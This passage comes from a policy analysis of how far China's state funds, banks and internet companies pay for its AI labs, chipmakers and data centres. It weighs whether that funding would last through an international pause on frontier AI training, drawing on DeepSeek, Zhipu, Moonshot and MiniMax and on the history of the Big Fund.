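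The national security case for a rescue is that the United States could lose its lead if its AI companies collapsed. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump reasoned this way about Huang, fearing both that the stock market would fall and that a Chinese firm would hire him away. The fear of losing people to China could also justify paying to keep a whole research team in the country.

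A pause would weaken the usual objection to bailouts, that they reward recklessness, because the government itself would have stopped the companies from doing what their investors paid for. But if China had stopped training too, the case for a bailout would also be weaker, because American labs would not fall behind in the meantime. The government would only need to preserve what the labs required to restart. That might mean paying researchers or taking over some computing contracts, while letting shareholders and most lenders take their losses. Because computing makes up most of a lab's costs, this would be much cheaper than a full bailout.

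### Fewer owners, or a weaker industry?

Consolidation would mostly change who owns the data centres. A building with a power connection works as well for Microsoft as for CoreWeave, and a new owner without the old debts can charge less. The United States would lose capacity only if construction stopped for a long time or the chips aged while creditors argued over them.

Labs are fragile because much of their value is in the knowledge of people who can resign. A merger could put more chips behind one research team and save the cost of training two similar models, but it would leave fewer groups pursuing different ideas and give customers less choice. Some researchers might leave to start their own companies, particularly if the pause had stopped the work they most wanted to do. They would probably stay in the United States, but a buyer who had paid for a complete team might not have one when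 training resumed.

The telecoms collapse supports both views. The fibre remained after its owners failed, but North America's big equipment makers did badly. Lucent merged with Alcatel of France in 2006, Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and China's Huawei became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. The crash was only one cause, since Lucent and Nortel had made serious mistakes and Huawei had strong products and state support. Still, a country can keep its infrastructure through a wave of bankruptcies but lose the companies able to build the next generation.

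## How much of Chinese AI is paid for by the state?

The Chinese state pays for much of the country's effort to make its own chips, but for only a small part of its leading AI models. Most of the money for those models comes from internet companies, founders and stock-market investors, all of whom could withhold it during a pause.

State money can come from a city government that buys shares with tax revenue, a state-owned bank that lends, or a state-owned company, such as China Mobile, that invests its profits. The banks and companies have to earn a return, so they may behave more like private investors than a ministry would. Counting all three sources as "the state" gives the highest plausible estimate of the state's share of AI funding.

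### Where the money comes from

No single total covers Chinese AI, and the figures below cannot be added together because some are amounts companies have raised and others are plans covering several years.

| Source | Example | Raised or announced? | Mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet companies' profits | Alibaba: over $53 billion in three years | Announced | Data centres, chips and the companies' own models |
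| Private funding rounds | All Chinese AI companies: $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024 | Raised | Models and applications |
| Share and bond sales | Zhipu: about $5 billion in September 2026 | Raised | Models |
| State bank finance | Bank of China: at least 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) in five years | Announced | The whole AI supply chain |
| State investment funds | Third phase of the Big Fund: 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | Announced | Chips |

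The internet companies have the steadiest income. Tencent made a profit of 194 billion yuan ($27 billion) in 2024, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly made about $33 billion. Alibaba made 130 billion yuan ($18 billion) in the year to March 2025, though its profits fell sharply later that year as it spent heavily on rapid delivery. Their combined profit of about $78 billion was more than nine times the size of China's national AI fund. A pause would do little direct harm to the advertising, games and online shopping that produce most of this profit. Like Google and Meta, these companies could therefore support AI teams for years without state help.

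The figure for private funding rounds comes from *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). The total for 2026 will probably be far higher, since DeepSeek's two rounds alone may have brought in about $20 billion.

Some of this "private" money comes from the state. Venture capital firms invest other people's money. In 2026 their new money came mainly from national and local government funds, according to *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*, a report by Gu, Guan and colleagues for the business magazine Caixin. A lab can therefore have state money behind it even if all its listed investors are private firms.

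Bank finance is the hardest part to measure. Bank of China's January 2025 promise covers shares and bonds as well as loans, and there is no public total for how much of the money companies have received. Banks usually want steady income or assets they can seize, so a data-centre owner or chip factory is a more natural borrower than a lab with large losses.

### How a guidance fund works

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that a central or local government sets up to draw other money into industries it favours. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, describe the usual arrangement:

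1. A government puts in money from its budget, which comes from taxes and land sales.
2. Other investors add to it as limited partners, meaning that they supply money but do not choose the investments. They are often state-owned companies or banks, although Chinese officials call their contributions "social capital".
3. A government agency acts as general partner, the partner that makes the investment decisions. It can veto investments that do not suit national or regional plans.
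4. The fund buys shares in companies directly or, more often, puts money into other funds. Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the money went through at least one other fund.
5. The fund has to meet policy goals as well as earn a return. Many funds must invest in local companies, in particular industries, or in companies at a particular stage of growth.

The fund can draw in private money. Private investors can put money into the same venture funds, or they can buy shares in a company because they see the government's investment as a sign that officials approve of it.

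This structure makes the announced size of a fund a poor guide to what it spends. Suppose a city announces a 10 billion yuan fund. The city promises 6 billion, and a state bank and a state-owned company promise the rest. The fund then commits 2 billion to a venture fund, which raises another 3 billion from private investors. Newspapers could report a 10 billion yuan fund and a 5 billion yuan fund, but 2 billion would appear in both totals. Investors usually hand over their money only as managers find companies to invest in, so AI companies might have received only a few hundred million yuan after a year.

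### The three national funds

The three funds that people most often cite as evidence of state support have quite different purposes:

| Fund | Announced size | Set up | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | May 2024 | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | January 2025 | AI companies |
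| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund | About 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) | December 2025 | Young technology companies |

The Big Fund is China's national semiconductor investment fund. The finance ministry owns about 17% of its third phase, and China's six largest state banks together own about a third. This makes the banks important investors in the chip industry as well as lenders to it.

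The national AI fund is the most relevant to the labs but also the smallest. One of its founding partners was the Big Fund's third phase, so adding the sizes of the two funds would count some money twice. In May, Gu and colleagues reported that the Big Fund's third phase would probably lead DeepSeek's funding round, but when the round closed in June, the state investor was the national AI fund.

The venture capital fund has the largest headline figure, but it offers frontier labs the least. Its trillion yuan is a 20-year target, averaging about $7 billion a year, and officials expect local governments and private investors to supply much of it. At the launch, they said the fund would invest no more than 50 million yuan in any one company and would concentrate on companies worth less than 500 million yuan. DeepSeek's first funding round valued it at about 700 times that 500 million yuan.

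Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee on competition with China that the fund's key targets also include robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world (Chan 2026). He testified that Chinese policymakers care less about building human-level AI than about using AI in factories, hospitals and government. A state with those priorities could spend heavily on AI without paying for many frontier training runs.

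### What the funds bought before 2023

Beraja and colleagues made the most detailed study of where the money goes. They combined two commercial investment databases with China's company register, which lists each company's shareholders. They traced the money from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of ownership and linked more than 90% of it to companies that made products or sold services.

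The government funds had total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. From 2000 to 2023 they invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. AI made up 23% of their investment and 21% of private venture funds' investment, so the government funds did not favour AI much more than private investors did.

The $184 billion total uses a broad definition of an AI company. Beraja and colleagues included any company whose registration mentioned a term from a list that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million companies qualified, and most of them had nothing to do with frontier models. The average company that received government money got about $19 million, which would pay for less than three hours of the computing Anthropic has to buy in the first year of its commitments.

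Government and private funds invested in different companies. Private funds clustered in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds were spread more evenly and were relatively more active in poorer provinces. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had produced three times as much software as government-backed ones. Output then grew faster at the government-backed companies, by around 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately backed companies still produced more in total.

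Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both government and private investment, about 71% got the government money first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors valued the government's choice more than the cash.

These patterns do not prove that government money caused the growth. Officials may have picked companies that were about to grow anyway, or that stood to win government contracts. The databases also rely partly on what funds disclose, which favours successful deals. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, says it remains unclear whether the results justified the cost. The data also end before today's labs raised their big funding rounds, so the study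 is better evidence of how Chinese state investors operate than of who pays for DeepSeek.

### Who pays for the labs?

All four of the best-known Chinese stand-alone labs have some link to state money, but none appears to get most of its money from the state.

| Lab | Latest revenue | Large fundraising | State investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not published | Over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), June 2026 | National AI fund, China Mobile, China Telecom |
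| Zhipu | 724 million yuan (about $100 million) in 2025 | HK$39.3 billion ($5 billion), September 2026 | Local governments in Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai |
| Moonshot | $300 million a year, at the June 2026 rate | Over $2 billion, May 2026 | China Mobile |
| MiniMax | $79 million in 2025 | About $620 million, January 2026 | Reportedly a Shanghai state investor |

DeepSeek is the best test, because reporters have learned who paid for most of its first funding round. The state was one of several investors by the time the round closed, although Lazarus wrote in May that the cheque for the company's first outside investment "came from the Chinese government". The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported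 by Tencent and CATL* (2026). That left about 15 billion yuan for the state's national AI fund, the online retailer JD.com and the games company NetEase together. The fund therefore supplied at most about 30% of the round, which would have bought at most about 4% of the company.

The national AI fund seems to have gained more influence over DeepSeek than the other outside investors did. They reportedly put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The fund invested directly, according to the news site Catenaa, and was the only outside investor to receive voting rights, according to Yellow's *DeepSeek Lands $7.4B But State Fund Claims Sole Voting Rights*. Neither is an especially strong source, but company records show that DeepSeek used a similar partnership for its second round. A 4% vote could not outweigh Liang's, though a Chinese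 founder might hesitate to ignore a shareholder that represents Beijing.

DeepSeek suspended its second funding round in July, though investors were still interested. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that Liang was frustrated by online accounts of what he had told investors. By early August DeepSeek had reopened talks with a target of 50 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). In October investors were ready to invest at least 80 billion yuan.

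DeepSeek has not announced the final amount. Company records from November list the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom as investors, alongside Tencent, CATL and several private investment firms, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The state's share of the second round could be larger or smaller than its share of the first.

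Liang may be more willing than most investors to pay for research during a pause. Managers have told investors that DeepSeek will put major research advances ahead of quick profits. But his fortune more than doubled, to $36 billion, after the first funding round raised DeepSeek's value. Much of it is therefore in DeepSeek shares, which would be hard to turn into cash during a pause.

**Zhipu**, also known as Z.ai, relied on local governments more heavily before it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Between March and July 2025, investment companies owned by governments in four cities invested about 2.8 billion yuan in it. That was almost as much as Zhipu's adjusted loss for 2025, which Gu and colleagues put at 3.18 billion yuan.

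In September, Zhipu raised about 12 times as much from the stock market as it had from those local governments. Yicai's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026) reports that at least six investors bought the new shares, all independent of the company. They could still have included state investors, since "independent" only means that they had no connection to Zhipu.

About $3 billion of the $5 billion was debt, in the form of convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for Zhipu shares at an agreed price. The bonds pay no interest, so investors were mostly hoping the share price would rise. They fall due in 2027. If a pause pushed the shares below the agreed price, investors would want their $3 billion back, and Zhipu might have to repay them during the pause. The remaining $2 billion would cover about four years of losses at the 2025 rate, or less if Zhipu's spending has grown since. Zhipu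 is more exposed to lenders than Anthropic was when it listed, because Anthropic owed little money of its own.

**Moonshot**, which makes the Kimi models, depends most on selling new shares. Its older investors include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firms IDG Capital and HSG. China Mobile joined a funding round in May with the delivery company Meituan and the private equity firm CPE, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Investors valued Moonshot at $8 billion in February and $50 billion by autumn.

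Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in September and hopes to complete it in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) reports that the company also considered selling shares in Shanghai, partly because it needed cash. If a pause began before the listing, Moonshot could end up seeking a rescue sooner than its rivals.

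**MiniMax** has the weakest visible link to the state. It also listed in Hong Kong in January, and its earlier investors included Alibaba and Tencent. It lost about $250 million in 2025, and more than 70% of its revenue came from outside China.

These labs' valuations depend even more on expected growth than Anthropic's does. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation was about 167 times its annualized June revenue, compared with about 22 times for Anthropic in November. Moonshot's revenue had risen by half between April and June, so the true multiple was probably lower by the autumn. But Gu and colleagues quote a venture investor who put Zhipu and MiniMax at more than 100 times yearly revenue in May. If a pause made investors doubt future growth, Chinese labs could lose a larger share of their value than American ones.

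### Less money than the American companies

Chan testified in April that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, have "far less access to capital" than their American competitors. At the same hearing, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute said that Chinese companies lack America's vibrant capital markets. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $163 billion each.

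The gap is due partly to money and partly to American export controls, which keep the best AI chips out of China. Because of those controls, Chinese companies could not easily spend $650 billion on computing even if investors offered it. Chan argues that shortages of money and chips have pushed Chinese labs to make their models cheaper to train and run.

Chinese labs raised much more money after Chan testified, but they are still far behind American labs. DeepSeek's first funding round set a record for a first round by a Chinese technology start-up, but would cover less than six weeks of the computing payments Anthropic owes in the year from October 2026. Most Chinese venture firms also find it hard to raise money. Gu and colleagues report that venture firms were seeking about 2.5 times as much as investors had available, and that the ten largest managers took about 80% of what investors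 supplied in 2025.

A shortage of capital can make a pause easier to survive. A lab that could never borrow or commit to spending hundreds of billions of dollars has fewer fixed bills when its growth stops. Beijing's limits on American investment have a similar effect, because they leave Chinese labs with less American funding to lose.

### Chips and data centres

The state plays a much larger part in chipmaking. A chip factory costs billions of dollars before it sells anything. Export controls also stop Chinese factories from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, so they repeat steps on older machines, which raises costs and spoils more chips. Private investors would have little reason to accept those losses if they could buy shares in a lab instead, but the Chinese government wants a supply of chips that the US cannot cut off.

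Chan compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The government supports companies that make chipmaking equipment, including SiCarrier, AMEC, NAURA and SMEE. The chip factories aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei supplied about half of those. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90% of that market.

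Even here, some companies have outgrown state support. CXMT, a memory chipmaker, began with money from the city government of Hefei. After losing 2.8 billion yuan a year earlier, it made a profit of 33 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than half the size of the national AI fund. The profit came from a worldwide shortage of memory chips for AI data centres. If a pause ended that shortage, CXMT would lose income even if its state shareholders stayed committed.

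The state's share of funding for data centres falls between its shares for chips and models. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance build many of the largest data centres with their own money. State-owned telecoms companies also build them, and China Mobile alone planned to spend about 37 billion yuan ($5 billion) on computing in 2025. Most of that money comes from phone and internet customers, who would keep paying their bills during a pause.

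### How far are the labs "state-directed"?

Chinese chipmaking is largely state-directed. The government chose the goal, supplied much of the early money and still pays for work that private investors might avoid. Data centres are less state-directed, because private and state-owned companies both build them and expect customers to pay.

The state has more influence over the model makers than its spending suggests. It can decide who may invest in a company and how the company must be organised. DeepSeek's first round was closed to foreign investors, according to several people who spoke to Gu and colleagues. Moonshot had to replace its overseas holding company with a Chinese one before it could apply to list. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* links that change to new demands from regulators. The Wire China's opinion piece *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*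 calls China's recent approach to innovation "platform state capitalism". The term fits DeepSeek's first round, in which private investors supplied most of the money but the state fund was reportedly the only outside investor to get a vote.

Officials could use this influence to press Tencent or a state bank to support a struggling lab, but the company or bank would still have to provide the cash. The national AI fund is too small to replace the private investors. Investors were ready to put 80 billion yuan into DeepSeek's second round, a third more than the fund's entire capital.

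## Would Chinese state money last through a pause?

The Chinese government could afford to keep the country's AI labs open through a pause of several years. It would very probably keep paying for chips, but its support for the labs is less certain. The officials who oversee most state funds want local growth, a safe return or progress on the latest national priority, and a lab that could not train new models would offer them less of all three.

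### Why the money could last

Guidance funds often run for much longer than a pause of two or three years. Xiamen Municipal Government's *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (2025), a set of measures on using government funds to support local industry, allows funds backed by the city's science venture fund to last up to 12 years, with the government supplying up to 70% of the money. A two-year pause would use up a sixth of that time. Once a fund has bought a lab's shares, the lab normally keeps the money even if officials become nervous.

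The central government asks these funds to be patient. The *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025) tell them to invest against the economic cycle and to make follow-on investments where a project needs long-term support. Under these rules, supervisors should not judge a fund by a single project's or year's profit or loss, and managers who did their work properly should not be blamed for ordinary losses. Officials wrote the rules because many managers had been too afraid of losses, so the rules describe how Beijing wants the funds to behave more than how they have behaved.

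One of the rules could reduce the labs' funding. Finance departments are supposed to pay money into a fund as it finds investments, so that cash does not sit idle. If a pause left a fund with few AI projects worth backing, its government might pay in less or expect the fund to invest elsewhere.

State banks can also wait longer than most private lenders. In late 2022, a road-building company owned by the city of Zunyi could not repay its debts on time, and its banks agreed to extend 15.6 billion yuan of loans by 20 years, with no principal due for the first ten. Banks could offer similar terms to the owner of a half-empty data centre. The labs would benefit less, because they have few assets that a bank would accept as security.

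The state can also support share prices. MNI's *China Eyes More Tech IPOs, State Funds To Curb Volatility* reported in January 2026 that, according to policy advisers, state capital would keep buying and selling funds that hold baskets of shares to calm market swings. The purchases would mostly help chipmakers listed on the mainland, not Zhipu and MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong.

### The record in chips

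The chip industry is the best evidence that Chinese state funding can continue after disappointing results. According to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*, the national chip fund was meant to help China make 40% of the chips it needed by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The research firm IC Insights estimated that China made about 16% in 2020. Beijing had added a second phase to the fund in 2019, and in 2024 it added a third, slightly larger than the first two combined.

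The fund also kept investing in companies while they lost money. CXMT lost more than 30 billion yuan between 2022 and 2024, yet in October 2023 the Big Fund's second phase agreed to put about 14.6 billion yuan into one of its factories. At the time, few people had predicted the shortage that made CXMT so profitable in early 2026.

American export controls made the state more willing to pay. The United States put Yangtze Memory, China's main maker of flash memory, on its trade blacklist in December 2022. Within about three months, the Big Fund committed another 12.9 billion yuan to the company.

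New money was still arriving in 2026:

- In June, chip companies and other investors formed a 3.91 billion yuan "patient capital" fund as American controls tightened, according to Cao (2026), in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*.
- In July, the state-owned insurer China Life agreed to supply 4.999 billion yuan of a 5 billion yuan chip fund, according to Li (2026), in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*.
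- In September, the new five-year plan for electronics made chips its top priority, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026).

The Big Fund also became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, according to *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026). The fund received the new shares in exchange for its stake in a SMIC subsidiary, so the deal is evidence that it stayed invested but not that it added cash.

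A training pause would not remove the reason for any of this spending. China would still want chips for phones, cars, weapons and existing AI models, and the United States might well keep its export controls. The argument applies less easily to the labs, because engineers at a loss-making chip factory are still learning to make a product the state needs, while a paused lab would need permission before it could make one.

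### Cities are short of money, but Beijing is not

Local governments used to pay for much of their investment by selling land to property developers. Those sales raised 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021. In the first ten months of 2026 they raised 1.85 trillion yuan, down 25.8% from a year earlier (Chen 2026, *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据*). Government spending on science and technology rose 0.5% in the same period.

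Tax revenue looks healthier. Central government revenue rose 7.5% and local revenue 2.9% in the ten months to October, according to Xinhua's *China's fiscal revenue maintains steady growth on higher tax receipts* (2026). But some of the growth will not last. Cheng (2026) reports in *China's Fiscal Revenue Returns to Growth, but Spending Remains Weak* that people with offshore trusts paid more than 120 billion yuan of tax in October, much of it owed from earlier years. Total revenue rose by only about 76 billion yuan that month and would have fallen by about 2% without those payments.

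The government's income also depends partly on AI. Chen attributes some of the 5.9% rise in corporate income tax revenue to demand for AI computing and advanced memory. Revenue from the tax on share trading rose 54.1% because the stock market was busy. If a pause hurt chip companies and share prices, it would reduce the state's revenue just as labs began asking for help.

Even so, the amounts labs need are tiny for a national government. Zhipu and MiniMax together lost about 5 billion yuan in 2025, which the Chinese state collects in less than two hours. DeepSeek's first funding round equaled about 0.25% of the state's revenue over ten months. Beijing could therefore afford to support the labs even if some financially weak cities could not.

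The distinction matters because Zhipu got its early state money from cities. Hangzhou and Shanghai are among the richest in China and could probably keep investing. Poorer places have less freedom, partly because of central government restrictions on new funds. *从扩规模到提质量* (Wang 2026), written for the rating agency Dagong, explains that rules issued in June 2026 bar counties and urban districts, in principle, from setting up new government investment funds. The State Council had already forbidden local governments to borrow illegally to pay into funds, or to force state-owned companies and banks to contribute. If officials obeyed those earlier rules during a pause, they would lose two of the quickest ways to raise rescue money.

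### When investors ask for their money back

Chinese investment is often less long-term than it looks, because many deals include a redemption (or buy-back) clause. This clause requires the company or its founder to buy back the investor's shares if something goes wrong, most often if the company has not listed on a stock exchange by an agreed date. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) finds such clauses in more than 90% of Chinese private investment deals. About two thirds of the clauses make the founders personally liable.

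The price is typically the original investment plus 8% to 15% a year, according to ECGI, a research network on corporate governance. Suppose a fund invests 100 million yuan in a lab that has five years to list. If the lab misses the deadline and the clause carries 10% simple interest, the fund can demand 150 million yuan. A pause that kept AI companies from listing could therefore leave labs owing this money when they were least able to pay it.

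State investors use these clauses too. Shenzhen Capital Group, which is backed by the local government, had invested 109.2 billion yuan in 1,825 projects by July 2024. In about a year and a half, it advertised for lawyers to handle 41 sets of disputes, 35 of which involved buy-backs, according to Caixin Global's *China's PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024).

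Investors rarely get all their money back. The law firm Lifeng Partners studied hundreds of court decisions and found that judges sided with the investors in more than 82% of cases, but only 4.62% of those cases ended in full repayment. The lawsuits can still destroy a company, because once one investor demands payment, the others have reason to do the same before the cash runs out. Founders who cannot pay may face frozen assets, travel restrictions and a place on a national credit blacklist, which can prevent them from starting another company (Chambers).

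The risk of buy-back demands differs between labs. Zhipu and MiniMax have already listed, which normally ends an investor's right to demand a buy-back for a missed listing. DeepSeek's main outside investors reportedly agreed not to sell for five years. Moonshot hopes to list in early 2027, so if its contracts follow the usual pattern, a pause that began before then could put its founders under pressure to buy back shares. Smaller labs that are years from a listing would be at greater risk.

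Officials have recognised the problem. By February 2026, investors were invoking buy-back clauses much more often, and industry guidance was urging them to do so reasonably, according to Caixin Global's *Why China’s Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026). In May, the agency that supervises central state-owned companies quietly issued new rules for their investment funds, according to Trivium China's *SASAC nibbles at the VC repurchase problem* (2026). Beijing could tell state funds to suspend their claims during a pause, but it has much less power over private investors, and a state fund that waited while they sued might recover nothing.

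### Why state funds avoid losses and crowd together

Fund managers have personal reasons to be careful. Fortune (2024) reported that some state funds have required managers to guarantee returns, and that managers have had to explain to the state why a company failed and lost public money. Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025) also attributes the funds' caution to strict supervision of state assets. Putting more money into a paused lab would be hard to defend if the lab later failed, despite what the State Council has said about tolerance.

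The safest choice for an official is often to fund what every other official is funding. Yang (2025) reports in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* that He Jie, a national political adviser, complained that government funds' investments overlapped heavily. China had more than 2,000 such funds in mid-2024, managing about 4.5 trillion yuan.

AI has benefited from this habit. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Chinese private investment funds invested 565.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 32% from a year earlier, and that nearly 68% of the money went into information technology, chips and biotechnology. State-backed managers handled 71% of the market's capital. Wu Xiaopeng, a senior manager at a state-owned fund whose projects are mostly AI-related, warned that "emotion is running ahead of evidence".

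Chinese AI funding can fall quickly. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) reports that it fell significantly in 2019 as investors became stricter in judging which start-ups could survive, even though experts had described state and venture support as apparently "unlimited". Beijing's national plan to lead the world in AI was then only two years old, and its goal had not changed.

If priorities changed, officials could also redirect government funds away from frontier AI labs within the existing rules. The central government's trial rules on where these funds may invest, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), require them to choose industries listed as encouraged in national catalogues. AI would almost certainly stay in those catalogues during a pause. But officials could satisfy the rules by funding robots, medical software or factory automation, which would all produce visible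 results sooner than an idle frontier lab.

Private investors might not be able to replace lost state money. Government funds supplied more than 80% of the money in China's private investment market by late 2024, according to Caixin Global (2025). DeepSeek and Moonshot can attract investment from Tencent and other rich companies, but nearly every fund a less famous lab approached might depend on money from the same government.

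### Two expensive failures and a corruption scandal

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, was supposed to become one of China's most advanced chipmakers. Its founders set it up in 2017 with a Wuhan district government and announced plans worth about 128 billion yuan. The district paid 200 million yuan for a 10% stake. The private company that held the other 90% reportedly never paid its 1.8 billion yuan share.

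HSMC looked credible for a while. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at Taiwan's TSMC, and bought a chip-printing machine from the Dutch company ASML. It soon pledged the machine to a bank for a loan of about 580 million yuan. In July 2020 the district admitted the project was short of money, after about 15 billion yuan of investment. Wuhan took over the company that November. In February 2021 HSMC, which had never sold a chip, told its remaining staff to leave.

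Tsinghua Unigroup was far larger. Tsinghua University owned 51% of it, and its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, borrowed heavily to buy chip companies at home and abroad. Lenders assumed the state would back it. In November 2020, when its debts totaled around 200 billion yuan, it failed to repay a bond of 1.3 billion yuan. A court took charge of its restructuring the following year, and a group of investors that included state funds bought it for 60 billion yuan in 2022. In 2025 a court found that Zhao had illegally taken state assets worth about 470 million yuan and gave him a suspended death sentence, which in China usually becomes life in prison.

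Unigroup's most important chip business, Yangtze Memory, survived. The state let the parent company default, changed its owners and kept the factory running. If Beijing treated AI labs the same way, their shareholders and lenders could lose a lot of money while the research teams kept working.

In July 2022 investigators turned to the Big Fund itself. Their targets included its general manager, Ding Wenwu, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed its investments. Beijing replaced people but kept the fund, and began its third phase two years later. An investigation could still do harm during a pause by making other managers afraid to approve anything unusual.

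These cases suggest that Beijing keeps supporting an industry much more reliably than it does a single company. HSMC had weak owners and no working product, so its collapse is weak evidence of how officials would treat DeepSeek. Chinese AI as a whole would be much safer during a pause than any particular lab.

### When the state caused the crash

Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese regulators hurt internet companies in roughly the way investors might hurt American labs in a pause. In November 2020 they stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $34 billion of shares, two days before it was due to list. In April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. They removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, and later fined it about 8 billion yuan. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core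 subjects, which destroyed most of that industry's value almost immediately.

Alibaba's New York shares fell by about 80% between October 2020 and October 2022. The campaign was a major cause, though slower growth and higher interest rates also contributed. Foreign investors also became much more wary of China, and by 2024 one Chinese venture investor complained that "we are like lepers", according to Fortune. State funds became more important partly because those investors had left.

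The campaign casts serious doubt on whether China would offer AI companies a stable refuge. The government was willing to wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of private wealth for political reasons, and the companies it targeted now pay for many of China's best models. A pause would give officials new powers over the same companies, which they might use for more than limiting training runs.

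But the internet companies kept their engineers, their data centres and most of their profits. Alibaba released its first Qwen language models in 2023, less than a year after its shares reached their low. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng at an event to encourage private business. Companies with income from other businesses built frontier models despite a large fall in valuations. A similar fall would be more dangerous for Moonshot, which depends on selling shares.

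### Do good companies want government investors?

State support also depends on whether the best teams will accept it. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) tested this in late 2019 with 688 Chinese fund managers, who together handled nearly $1 trillion. These managers choose start-ups and buy shares in them with money they raise from investors.

Each manager rated 20 invented investors from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly varied the investors' size, location, government ties and other features. Managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO, a large Chinese data company, promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

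Government ties lowered an investor's rating by about 0.11 points, compared with an average rating of 6.4. The difference is small, but Colonnelli and colleagues estimate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid such an investor. Ties to the central government lowered the rating by 0.33 points, while ties to local government had no clear effect. Only privately owned managers rated investors with government ties lower, and those with the best results lowered their ratings the most. In later surveys, managers complained most about political interference in their decisions.

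The result suggests that state funds might preserve weaker labs during a pause instead of the best ones, because strong labs would have other sources of money and could turn the state down, while weaker ones would accept whatever they could get. There is some evidence that state funds already choose or manage companies less well. Government-owned managers earned lower returns than private ones in Colonnelli and colleagues' data, and *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021) concludes that start-ups seem to do worse when the manager backing them is wholly government-owned. Neither finding proves that government ownership was the cause, because the state may take on harder or less profitable projects on purpose.

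The experiment is also several years old, and it tested fund managers, not labs. Managers can be choosy when other investors are available, but many of those investors have since left. DeepSeek could have filled its first funding round without the national AI fund, but took its money anyway, perhaps because official approval was useful.

In a second experiment, 312 investors rated hypothetical fund managers and scored those who already had government investors 0.65 points higher, the largest effect of any feature tested. If government funds stayed with a lab during a pause, private investors might see that as a reason to stay too, but many could leave if a government fund did.

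### What would Beijing pay for during a pause?

If China agreed to stop training more powerful models, its government could still spend money on AI in several ways. These kinds of spending differ in how much they would help China resume training later and how easily another country could check them.

| Spending | Would it preserve the ability to train? | Would a pause forbid it? | How could a partner check? |
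|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' salaries | Yes, if they kept doing related work | Not the pay, but possibly the research | Interviews, publications and whistleblowers |
| Chip factories | Yes, by supplying more chips for the restart | Not under a simple cap on training | Factory inspections and chip counts |
| Data centres | Yes, if they could switch from inference to training | Probably not, if inspectors had access | Power use, satellite images and inspections |
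| Applications | Partly | No | Little need to check |
| Military AI | Yes, if it involved large models | Only if the agreement covered the military | Very difficult without access to secret sites |

Paying salaries would be the cheapest way to preserve skills. Employing 5,000 researchers and engineers at 2 million yuan each per year would cost 10 billion yuan a year, a sixth of the national AI fund. Universities and state laboratories could employ some of them. An agreement that also restricted research, as *The Closing Window* proposes, would limit what these people could do. The research restrictions would also be the hardest part to enforce, because a team working on better training methods might look much like one working on cheaper inference.

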